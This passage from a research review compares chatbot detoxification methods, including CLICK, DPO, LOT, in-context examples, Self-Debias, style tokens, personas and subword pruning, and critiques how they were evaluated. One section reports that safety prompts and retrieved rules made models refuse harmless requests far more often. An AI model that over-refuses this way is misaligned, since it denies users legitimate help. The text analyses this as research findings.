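Most of CLICK's advantage does not depend on its pairing rule. When Zheng and colleagues paired toxic and safe replies at random, toxicity probability was 0.105, still well below Director's 0.164. Pairing each toxic reply with the least probable safe one gave 0.200. CLICK probably does well with random pairs because it penalises toxic replies that BlenderBot tends to generate. Many of the toxic messages in BAD came from people or other bots, and BlenderBot may rarely have generated anything like them.

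Cringe had done much better in Adolphs and colleagues' own test. They used toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts and reported the share of replies that a classifier judged safe. The last column gives the result of a second check with Perspective.

| Method | Safe, trained classifier | Safe, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, untreated | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 93.8% |
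| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Cringe, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The trained classifier had also labelled the replies for Cringe's second round, but Perspective, which had not, also gave Cringe a nearly perfect score. The two studies' results may differ partly because the models generated replies differently. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, so a method could pass their test by keeping toxic replies from ranking first. Zheng and colleagues sampled 25 replies at random, so unlikely toxic replies could still appear. The studies also used different prompts, and Adolphs and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments from the same collection as their test.

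### From 25 replies to one

A toxicity probability of 0.450 does not mean that 45% of replies are toxic. If every reply has the same chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply among 25 is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.450

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.55^(1/25), or about 2.4%. For CLICK, the same calculation gives 0.35%.

These rates are minimums, because some prompts are more provocative than others. Suppose half the prompts never draw a toxic reply from a model, and each reply to the other half has an 8.8% chance of being toxic. About 90% of the risky prompts then draw at least one toxic reply in 25, so the toxicity probability over all prompts is again about 0.45, but the average rate per reply is 4.4%. In the extreme case, 45% of prompts always draw toxic replies and the rest never do, so the toxicity probability is still 0.45 but the rate per reply is 45%. The toxicity probability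 counts each prompt only once, however many toxic replies it draws. The function 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ is concave in p, so its average over unequal risks is lower than its value at the average risk.

The published toxicity probability for non-toxic fine-tuning is thus compatible with any average rate of toxic replies from about 2.4% to 45%. A method whose replies vary little can also gain an advantage over other methods on this measure. If a model gives nearly the same reply 25 times, the chance that at least one is toxic is close to the chance that a single reply is. GeDi and Director may therefore produce toxic replies more often than one would expect from their toxicity probabilities.

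### The classifier that labelled the pairs also scored the test

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on the human labels in BAD. They used this classifier to choose CLICK's training pairs and then to score all seven methods. They acknowledge that such a classifier's scores may be imperfect. CLICK could therefore have learned to avoid replies the classifier flags while still producing toxic ones it misses. The baselines learned from BAD's human labels, so they had less opportunity to adapt to the classifier's errors.

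Zheng and colleagues ran a human test, which provides a check on this problem. They drew 100 prompts from the BAD test set and, for each, showed three crowdworkers one reply from CLICK and one from a baseline. The workers chose the less offensive or biased reply, or neither.

| CLICK compared with | CLICK less toxic | Baseline less toxic | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | 37% | 10% | 53% |
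| Cringe | 36% | 11% | 53% |
| DExperts | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| GeDi | 22% | 18% | 60% |
| Director | 21% | 20% | 59% |

If each prompt counts as one observation, the 95% margins of error for the gaps are about 12 to 14 points. CLICK leads unlikelihood training by 27 points and Cringe by 25, well beyond those margins. Its 10-point lead over DExperts is less certain, and its gaps of 4 points with GeDi and 1 point with Director could easily be due to chance.

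The human ratings confirm that CLICK is safer than the two older training methods, but they neither confirm nor rule out that it produces half as many toxic replies as Director or GeDi. If toxic replies are rare, most pairs contain none, and 100 prompts are too few to show a twofold difference. Agreement among the workers was also only fair, with a kappa of 0.33.

The workers preferred one reply over the other in 47% of the comparisons between CLICK and unlikelihood training. If both methods had the minimum toxicity rates calculated above, fewer than 3% of pairs would contain a toxic reply. Either the true rates are much higher, or the workers often chose between replies that the classifier would have scored as equally safe.

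Human ratings of fluency and relevance were nearly tied in every comparison. For example, GeDi's replies won 23% of the fluency comparisons and CLICK's won 25%. GeDi's lack of variety would not show up in these ratings, because the workers saw only one of its replies to each prompt. A user who asks the chatbot to try again would be more likely to notice it.

### LOT and a stronger simple baseline

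Zheng and colleagues' automatic results don't include untreated BlenderBot, so they don't show how much non-toxic fine-tuning achieved. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) does show this, in a smaller comparison on BAD that tests a method called LOT on BlenderBot-small. Like DExperts, LOT uses one model trained on safe text and another trained on toxic text. DExperts runs both models each time it generates a token, whereas LOT uses them only during training, so the finished chatbot runs alone and at its usual speed.

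LOT's loss adds two terms to ordinary training:

ξ × ordinary loss − γ × D(model, toxic model) + λ × D(model, safe model)

The weights ξ, γ and λ set the strength of each term. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of next-token probabilities are. It is the mean distance of the two sets from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

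For example, suppose only "idiots" and "loud" are possible next words. The toxic model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safe model gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the chatbot starts at 0.5 each. Its divergence from each model is 0.15, so with equal weights the two added terms cancel. If the chatbot moves to 0.1 and 0.9, its divergence from the safe model is zero and its divergence from the toxic model is 0.53. The added terms then sum to −0.53, which lowers the loss. LOT makes this comparison for the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't need pairs of toxic and safe replies.

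The next table gives toxicity scores from a classifier in ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research. Defender is an earlier method that finds the words that led to an unsafe reply, masks them and generates a new reply.

| System | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small, untreated | 3.13 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all of BAD | 2.83 | 15.7 |
| Defender | 2.48 | 8.1 |
| LOT, with only the toxic model | 1.27 | 7.7 |
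| LOT, with only the safe model | 1.23 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on safe BAD messages | 1.16 | 8.0 |
| LOT, complete | 0.61 | 7.3 |

Fine-tuning on safe messages removed almost two-thirds of the measured toxicity. LOT with only one of its two added terms did slightly worse than this baseline, but the complete method's toxicity score was half the baseline's. In Zheng and colleagues' study, unlikelihood training and Cringe did not clearly improve on the same kind of baseline.

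Khalatbari and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare LOT with Defender and with the model fine-tuned on all of BAD. The workers rated LOT safer than both. They did not compare LOT with the model fine-tuned on safe messages, the strongest baseline in the automatic test. The study did not include GeDi, DExperts, Director or Cringe, so it does not show where LOT would rank among Zheng and colleagues' seven methods.

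### Direct preference optimisation

CLICK trains on pairs of whole replies, and so does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has since become a standard method for training chatbots. Companies use it for large production models, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 series, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026). DPO takes a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. For detoxification, the preferred reply is the safe one. The loss is:

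−log σ(β × [log(π(safe)/π₀(safe)) − log(π(toxic)/π₀(toxic))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a scaling factor. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the log probability of the safe reply by 2 and lowers that of the toxic reply by 8, the value inside σ with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. CLICK requires a fixed gap between the two replies, while DPO measures how much that gap has changed since training began, so under DPO a safe reply that was initially very improbable doesn't need to become more probable than the toxic one.

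DPO needs a preferred reply for every rejected one. Unlikelihood training and Cringe can still be used when only undesirable behaviour is labelled, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out. DPO is also sensitive to wrong labels. If a classifier mistakes the toxic reply for the safe one, training makes the toxic reply more likely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) considers this sensitivity the main obstacle to using DPO on large, noisy data sets.

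### Models that write their own training pairs

In January 2026, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* presented self-reflective detoxification, a way for a language model to produce its own DPO pairs without human labels or a separate classifier. The model first reviews its own texts and lists words that often appear in toxic passages, such as "lazy", "stupid" and "hate". It then continues a set of prompts. Whenever it produces a listed word, it checks whether the sentence is toxic, and if so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. Each original sentence and its rewrite form a DPO pair.

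The study trained four instruction-following models and used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic on 4,000 test prompts. People produced the pairs in one comparison data set, ParaDetox, and ChatGPT produced those in the other, DetoxLLM.

| Model | Untreated | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Model's own pairs |
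|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The models' own pairs gave the lowest toxicity in all four cases. The study did not use Perspective to choose the pairs, so it avoids the circular scoring in the CLICK test. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed about the same or rose slightly. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 60.5% to 63.2%.

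Training with ParaDetox and training with the model's own pairs used different learning rates, which makes their results harder to compare. On three of the four models, the rate for ParaDetox was ten times lower. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model, so the lower rate may have limited the benefit of ParaDetox. On Llama 3, ParaDetox had the higher rate, but the model's own pairs still led by almost 9 points.

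The self-generated pairs also came from the same collection as the test prompts. The advantage was much smaller on toxic sentences from ParaDetox, where training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on its own ToxiGen pairs lowered the share of toxic continuations only from 9.2% to 7.3%.

This second test also included COUNT, a 2023 method that combines unlikelihood training with a margin between a toxic sentence and its safe rewrite, much as CLICK does. COUNT left 6.6% of continuations toxic when trained on ParaDetox. DPO left 6.4% when trained on pairs that the model had generated from ParaDetox prompts. The test had 4,000 sentences, so the difference is about ten continuations and could be chance.

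In both tests, the models continued statements rather than replying to a user, so the results don't show whether the trained models would agree less often with a toxic user. More than a third of the untreated models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts were toxic, but these prompts often consist of several hateful sentences in a row, which a model can continue in the same style. The rates in an ordinary conversation could be very different.

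## Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning and guided decoding

All seven methods in Zheng and colleagues' comparison involve training either the chatbot or a helper model. A language model can also pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, tested whether showing a chatbot conversations with safe replies would make its own reply safer. They tested this because if users find a new way to provoke a released chatbot, its operator can add a few examples immediately, whereas a filter or a fine-tuned model needs new data and more training.

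### ProsocialDialog, the source of the examples

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ProsocialDialog*, used GPT-3 and crowdworkers to write 58,137 conversations. GPT-3 wrote the problematic messages, starting from situations such as refusing treatment for a sick child, so that no worker had to write abuse. The workers wrote the replies, basing each one on a rule of thumb, such as "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others", and following instructions to ask questions, show empathy and suggest something better. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists the conversations among its safety data, together with BAD.

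ProsocialDialog contains much more disagreement than most dialogue collections. Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on it and on ordinary conversations, then tested Prost on offensive Reddit threads from ToxiChat. A classifier labelled 7.3% of Prost's replies as agreeing, about half DialoGPT's rate and less than a third of BlenderBot's. For a version that wrote out a rule of thumb before replying, it labelled only 4.6% as agreeing and 38.7% as disagreeing. However, a second classifier flagged 19.3% of that version's replies as offensive, against 6.0% for plain Prost. Kim and colleagues suspected that many of these flags were false alarms, because rejecting a prejudice often requires repeating it. They also warned that a chatbot trained only on ProsocialDialog could become negative in general.

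### Retrieving ten conversations

For each new conversation, Meade and colleagues' system selects up to ten examples from the roughly 42,000 conversations in ProsocialDialog's training set. They compared three ways to select them:

- Random selection ignores the new conversation.
- BM25, a keyword search formula, favours examples that share words with the new conversation, especially rare words.
- Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and selects the closest matches.

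If a user claims that people of some nationality always cheat, a keyword search might return conversations about cheating in exams. An embedding search is more likely to find conversations that express prejudice against other nationalities.

The prompt lists the examples, each under the line "A conversation between two persons", with the speakers labelled Person 1 and Person 2. The new conversation comes last in the same format and ends with the label of the next speaker. The model then writes that speaker's message.

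Replies became safer as the number of examples rose, and even a pool of ten conversations gave a large improvement. The order of the examples made little difference, and swapping the safe replies among the retrieved examples did no harm. The model therefore seems to copy the general manner of the replies without learning how each one answers a particular message. The subject of the examples still matters, because similar examples worked better than random ones, and the swapped replies all came from conversations similar to the new one.

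### Fine-tuning on safe replies, and the problem of constant apology

Meade and colleagues compared retrieval with three baselines. For the fine-tuning baseline, they trained the model on ProsocialDialog, SaFeRDialogues and three sets of ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning and retrieval therefore drew on many of the same safe replies, which makes this the study's closest comparison between training on examples and putting them in the prompt.

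*SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) trains a bot to respond when someone objects to what it has said. One group of workers wrote objections to unsafe messages at the end of excerpts from BAD, and another wrote polite acknowledgements of the objections, producing 7,881 short dialogues. After BlenderBot was trained on these dialogues, raters thought its replies to objections were more likely to lead to a civil conversation in 83% of comparisons with BlenderBot without this training.

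Nearly every acknowledgement in SaFeRDialogues is an apology, so a model trained only on this collection apologises even when it has no reason to. Ung and colleagues therefore added an equal share of ordinary conversations to the training data. In one trial, these conversations opened with short descriptions of the speakers, which SaFeRDialogues lacks, and the model apparently learned to apologise when a description was missing. It used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies to ordinary conversations, and only 40% of those uses made sense. Training without the descriptions lowered the rate to 6.1%, close to the original model's 4.7%.

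The final model still used "sorry" in 98.4% of its replies to objections, and five stock sentences made up 85% of those replies. It could also mistake the target of a complaint. When it mentioned that women could not vote until 1920 and the user called this sexist, it apologised as if the user had accused it of sexism. Apologising this often would be a particular problem in Meade and colleagues' test, where the user is usually the offensive speaker and is not owed an apology.

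### Self-Debias, guided decoding with a second prompt

The second baseline, Self-Debias, comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. It works like GeDi and DExperts but needs no helper model. The base model reads the text once as it stands and once after a sentence that encourages the unwanted behaviour: "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". Similar sentences describe hateful language, sexually explicit language, threats, swearing and attacks on someone's identity. For each candidate word w, the method computes the difference:

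Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | sentence + text)

A negative value means that the sentence made the word more likely, so the word is suspect. The new probability is:

p_new(w) ∝ α(Δ(w)) × p(w | text), where α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ) otherwise

The constant λ sets the strength. With several sentences, the method uses the lowest Δ for each word.

Suppose the text is "My neighbours are", and the model gives "idiots" a probability of 0.5, "loud" 0.3 and "kind" 0.2. When the sentence about rude language is added, "idiots" rises to 0.6 and the other two fall. For "idiots", Δ is −0.1, so with λ = 10 its weight becomes 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.18. The other weights stay the same, and after rescaling, "idiots" has a probability of 27%. With λ = 100, α would be almost zero, but Schick and colleagues never let it fall below 0.01, so "idiots" still has a probability of about 1%.

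The formula has little effect on rare words because it uses the difference between probabilities rather than their ratio. If the sentence raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold increase, Δ is −0.009, and λ = 10 lowers the slur's weight by only 9%.

Schick and colleagues argued against asking the model for polite text because language models of the time often misunderstood negation, as in "The following text does not contain a threat".

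Schick and colleagues tested the method on 1,225 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective flagged 61.1% of the continuations from untreated GPT-2 XL, 45.7% with λ = 10 and 29.5% with λ = 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 with λ = 10 and to 21.4 with λ = 100. With DAPT, 51.5% of continuations were flagged, but Schick and colleagues used only 10,000 documents for it, about a fifteenth of what Gehman and colleagues had used. In a human check of 100 prompts with λ = 100, raters judged 39.0% of the untreated continuations and 19.7% of the treated ones toxic, and they considered the treated text slightly more fluent.

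The third baseline was Director, which weights each possible next token by a built-in classifier's estimate of safety.

### Results for OPT-6.7B on DiaSafety

Meade and colleagues ran the main comparison on Meta's OPT-6.7B language model, which replied to about 1,000 messages from Sun and colleagues' DiaSafety dataset. They evaluated the replies mainly with Xu and colleagues' BAD classifier. They used embedding search to retrieve ten examples for each prompt. "Relevant" is the share of replies that another model classified as fitting the conversation, and the win rate is based on comparisons by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

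| Method | Safe, BAD classifier | Safe, Perspective | Relevant | Win rate, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, untreated | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Retrieved examples | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.3% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| Director | 79.8% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

According to the BAD classifier, retrieval helped almost as much as Director and slightly more than fine-tuning. Director's 2.3-point lead is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs.

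Fine-tuning scored 5 points better than retrieval on Perspective. Meade and colleagues suggest that Perspective wrongly flagged some of the retrieval model's replies, because it scores each reply without the conversation and these replies often argue with the user. That is plausible, but some of the replies really were rude. When a user wrote "You suck stupid tryhard", the retrieval model told the user to admit to being "not very good at anything". Counting the replies that contained words from a list of offensive words produced the same ranking as Perspective.

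### Testing the safety ranking

Director had an advantage when replies were scored by the BAD classifier, the main measure of toxicity. Meade and colleagues trained Director on toxic Wikipedia comments and on messages that people had written to fool earlier classifiers, and the BAD classifier was also trained on both datasets. Director may therefore have learned to avoid exactly what this classifier flags. Fine-tuning was also linked to the classifier, though more weakly, because the conversations in SaFeRDialogues start from BAD conversations.

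To check the result, Meade and colleagues scored some of the methods with two other classifiers. One was trained on ToxiGen and the other on hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows the share of replies that each classified as safe.

| Method | BAD classifier | Hate-speech classifier | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.8% | 76.9% | 61.0% |
| Ten random examples | 68.3% | 82.7% | 64.5% |
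| Ten examples, keyword search | 71.2% | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Ten examples, embedding search | 77.6% | 86.1% | 69.2% |
| Director | 79.8% | 85.3% | 65.5% |

Embedding search did better than Director on both of the other classifiers, though by less than a point on one of them. It beat random selection on all three. The check did not include fine-tuning or Self-Debias, so the ranking of retrieval and fine-tuning still rests on the BAD classifier's scores, and Perspective's scores give the opposite order.

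The BAD classifier also performs poorly on this kind of conversation. Sun and colleagues tested it on DiaSafety's labelled replies, where its average F1 was 66.5, compared with 50.8 for random labels and 40.8 for Perspective when it was given only the reply. These replies are unusually hard to classify because Sun and colleagues kept only those that look harmless on their own, and a model's replies would include more obvious cases. Even so, a classifier trained on DiaSafety reached 85.7 and would have been a better choice for evaluating replies.

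About 40% of DiaSafety concerns medical questions or users at risk of harming themselves. An unsafe reply to such a message is usually bad advice or indifference, which may not raise a toxicity score. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, a user wrote about wanting to die, and OPT-6.7B with retrieved examples replied that it felt like a burden to its family.

The conversations were also short. Each DiaSafety context is a single message, and contexts from the other collections had at most two exchanges, while the workers who built BAD often elicited unsafe replies late in a 14-turn conversation. A long conversation would leave less room in the prompt for examples and could make it harder to find examples that match it well.

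### Quality according to GPT-3.5 and human raters

Fine-tuning and Director made the replies safer but less relevant, and GPT-3.5 preferred their replies no more often than the untreated model's. For example, when a user claimed that Chinese people would always cheat, Director replied only, "Your opinion is quite wrong." The model with retrieved examples objected too, but it also answered the claim, saying, "The Chinese are not all cheaters."

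For each pair of methods, GPT-3.5 compared 256 pairs of replies. Each win rate in the table is a method's average against the other OPT-6.7B versions, excluding ties. The judging criteria included respectfulness and level of detail, so the win rate partly measures safety. It may also favour long replies, although GPT-3.5 was instructed to ignore length. In a separate test with the larger OPT-30B, retrieved examples made replies 38% longer on average. Meade and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the win rates.

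Human raters compared OPT-30B's replies with and without retrieved examples. The comparison covered 150 contexts from each of two collections, with three raters per context.

| Contexts | Quality | Retrieved examples preferred | Untreated preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | Prosocial | 71.1% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| ProsocialDialog | Engaging | 35.3% | 45.8% | 18.9% |
| ProsocialDialog | Coherent | 54.0% | 14.2% | 31.8% |
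| DiaSafety | Prosocial | 56.7% | 14.4% | 28.9% |
| DiaSafety | Engaging | 54.2% | 26.7% | 19.1% |
| DiaSafety | Coherent | 50.2% | 16.7% | 33.1% |

Retrieval clearly made the replies more prosocial, meaning more considerate of others and of social norms. On DiaSafety it also made them more engaging. On ProsocialDialog, however, raters found the untreated model more engaging, which contradicts Meade and colleagues' statement that retrieval did best on every quality. The 10-point gap is close to what chance could produce, and the raters agreed little on this question (kappa 0.16). DiaSafety is also the better test of new situations, because the ProsocialDialog contexts come from the same collection as the examples.

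Human raters did not compare retrieval with Self-Debias, Director or the fine-tuned OPT-6.7B. The closest comparison they made was with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta built on OPT-30B and fine-tuned on data including SaFeRDialogues. On DiaSafety, raters found OPT-30B with retrieved examples more prosocial in 61.6% of comparisons and BlenderBot 3 more prosocial in 11.3%. BlenderBot 3 was not trained on ProsocialDialog, so the gap reflects differences in both data and method.

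### Written rules in place of examples

A short written rule lengthens the prompt much less than ten example conversations do. Meade and colleagues tested two kinds of rule on OPT-6.7B. An instruction to be helpful and harmless raised the share of safe replies on DiaSafety from 57.8% to only 62.1%, and a rule of thumb from the best-matching ProsocialDialog conversation raised it to 64.3%. Ten random example conversations raised it more than either rule did.

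Kim and colleagues had more success with rules. They trained a model, Canary, to write a rule of thumb for each conversation, and added the rule to GPT-3's prompt. Raters preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as GPT-3's usual ones, both for prosociality and overall. GPT-3 is far larger than OPT-6.7B, and a rule written for the conversation probably fits better than one taken from a similar conversation. The two studies also measured different things, and a reply can become more considerate without crossing a classifier's threshold.

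Newer models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and a single sentence in the prompt now has a larger effect. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules in the prompt with fine-tuning, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One setup added a one-sentence reminder that the model could not answer questions that violate regulations. Another gave the model the option to look up relevant rules in a safety document. SafeChain and STAR-1 are published fine-tuning datasets of worked safety reasoning. The table gives averages over five tests of each kind for the 8-billion-parameter model.

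| Setup | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Rules looked up on demand | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuned on SafeChain | 71.8% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Trained to look up rules | 99.0% | 4.3% |

One sentence in the prompt improved safety more than fine-tuning on SafeChain did, but it more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that named 21 kinds of harm, and a system that retrieved rules for every request. In both cases, the models tended to match harmless requests to rules that did not apply.

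Wang and colleagues' own method, in the last row, combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and appears to avoid this trade-off. But the same guard model, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The low refusal rate also comes from a single test set, OR-Bench, and the harmless training requests came from the larger OR-Bench collection. Refusals fell from 15.1% to 5.2% on that test set, but the trained model refused slightly more often than the untreated one on each of the other four. Most of these tests concern dangerous requests, so they provide little evidence about insults or replies that agree with insults.

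Examples are less useful when the rules are complicated. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) tests whether five hand-written examples in the prompt can make Llama 3.1 follow detailed safety rules that differ between operators. The standard chat version remained too restrictive, and a version with less safety training often broke the rules.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model follows a fixed list of written rules when a user pressures it to break them. The rules forbid stereotyping and offensive language, among other things.

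Written principles and fixed examples also serve as baselines for prompts that assign a role. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had models answer as a mother or a school principal and reported better safety than with either baseline across five model families. The full method also has other role-playing copies of the model criticise each draft until they accept it, so its advantage does not come from the role description alone.

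## Styles and personas as a way to control toxicity

Researchers have tried several ways to give a chatbot the manner of speaking of a role such as "mother" or "school principal". One is a control token for a style, such as "calm", which the model learns in training. Another is a persona description of a few sentences, such as "My eyes are green". Models learn to use these descriptions from data sets like PersonaChat, in which two people talk while playing assigned characters. Operators of current chat models write the persona into the instructions, as in "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor", an example from *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025). The common "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt also describes a character. Persona vectors change the model's internal signals instead of its instructions.

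### Calm and hostile style tokens

Xu and colleagues tested style tokens in their 2020 study of BlenderBot. They used a classifier to label training replies with styles from a set of 215, ranging from "cheerful" to "cruel", and then trained a 400-million-parameter model on the labeled Reddit threads. For comparison, they also tested the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens.

For replies to Reddit conversations, the table gives the share that a safety classifier flagged and the share that contained a word from a list of offensive terms.

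| Token | Flagged by classifier | Contains a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Safe | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Formal | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% | 22.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |

The "calm" token cut flagged replies by about three-quarters, slightly more than the "safe" token did. The "relaxed" token more than doubled the use of listed words, perhaps because people who write in a relaxed style on Reddit also swear casually.

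The result was different when people judged the replies to the 180 provocative conversations from BAD.

| Token | Acceptable | Unsafe to most people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 12.8% |
| Calm | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Hostile | 21.1% | 40.6% |

The difference between "calm" and no token has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so "calm" could have helped or harmed slightly. It is very unlikely to have helped as much as the standard filter, which raised BlenderBot's share of acceptable replies by 32 points. The "hostile" token lowered the share of acceptable replies by 41 points.

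The "calm" token probably failed because it controls tone but not stance. There was room for improvement, since people rejected 38% of the replies without a token. When a user wrote that women belong in the home, the untreated BlenderBot replied, "They sure do," which is calm but agrees with the user. An acceptable answer to a provocation needs both an inoffensive tone and an acceptable stance, so hostility makes a reply unacceptable whatever its stance, but calmness doesn't stop the model from agreeing with the user. A change of tone would remove more of the flagged replies on Reddit, where rude language probably accounts for more of them.

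Another control token in the same study, used to make the full-sized BlenderBot avoid gendered words, showed a similar pattern of results. It lowered the share of flagged replies on Reddit from 10.0% to 5.3%. In the BAD test, people accepted 55.6% of this model's replies, compared with 55.0% for the untreated model. Xu and colleagues considered their style results inconclusive.

### One-sentence personas in BlenderBot and DialoGPT

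In *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested whether a persona that names only a social group affects harmful replies. They put sentences such as "I am a woman" before the user's message, using 17 personas that covered gender, race, sexual orientation and social class. The models were a 90-million-parameter BlenderBot, whose training data already included persona descriptions, and DialoGPT, which they first fine-tuned on PersonaChat.

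They ran four tests, each of which a reply could pass or fail:

- **Offensiveness:** the model replied to 2,500 prompts from crowdworkers' conversations and RealToxicityPrompts. A reply passed if neither a word list nor a classifier flagged it.
- **Harmful agreement:** the model replied to 3,604 statements that applied an insulting adjective to a social group. A reply passed unless its sentiment was positive.
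- **Occupations:** the model replied to 629 statements that members of a group can do a certain job. A reply passed unless its sentiment was negative.
- **Gendered pronouns:** the model answered 259 questions such as "What is the chef's name?" A reply passed if it contained no gendered pronoun.

The table gives pass rates, with averages over the 17 personas calculated from the published results.

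| Test | BlenderBot, no persona | BlenderBot, average persona | DialoGPT, no persona | DialoGPT, average persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 92.7% | 89.7% | 88.9% | 95.1% |
| Harmful agreement | 75.4% | 80.0% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Occupations | 69.3% | 83.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Gendered pronouns | 35.9% | 91.3% | 60.2% | 88.9% |

Sheng and colleagues concluded that personas can reduce harmful replies. BlenderBot's average pass rate over the four tests rose by 18 points, but 14 of those came from the pronoun test, which even a non-toxic reply like "I don't know his name" fails. Thirteen of the 17 personas made BlenderBot more offensive, while all 17 made DialoGPT less offensive.

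Both models scored better on harmful agreement, but the measure infers agreement from the sentiment of the reply. It would count a cheerful change of subject as agreement because the sentiment is positive, and it would miss the agreement in "Yes, they are all idiots" because the sentiment is negative. In a small check, the sentiment tool matched human labels of agreement 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

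The comparison also lacks a neutral persona. DialoGPT's fine-tuning conversations opened with persona descriptions, so a conversation without one was unfamiliar input. Ung and colleagues' bot learned to apologise when a description was missing, and a similar side effect could have lowered the scores in the no-persona condition here. A neutral persona such as "My eyes are green" would have been a better control, because it would show how much of the gain comes from having any description.

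BlenderBot with the persona "I am a Black person" had the lowest offensiveness score, 80.8%. Some of its failures may be false alarms, because Sheng and colleagues suggest that the classifier flagged phrases such as "I have many black friends", which may be offensive from an outsider but not from a Black speaker.

### ToxPrune: fewer swearwords on PersonaChat

PersonaChat is also a common test set for methods that don't change the persona. Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, used it to test ToxPrune, a more thorough kind of word blocking. ToxPrune splits 254 offensive words into the model's tokens, 404 in this case, and sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero. The operator can also delete the tokens from the model's files, so that someone who downloads the model cannot easily restore them. A second list protects harmless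 words that share tokens with the banned ones.

Lu and Lam applied the method to NSFW-3B, a model its makers had trained to swear, and to the base version of Llama 3.1. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 1.

| Share of the list removed | NSFW-3B, toxicity score | Llama 3.1, toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.13 | 0.00 |

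The scoring instructions required GPT-4 to count "dirty words" as toxic even when the speaker meant no harm, so the score partly measures whether a reply contains those words. For example, NSFW-3B replied to a user who liked horses by calling horses beautiful and strong, with a swearword for emphasis. GPT-4 gave this friendly reply a toxicity score of 0.3. After pruning, the model's reply scored 0.0, but it was about people talking to machines and did not mention horses.

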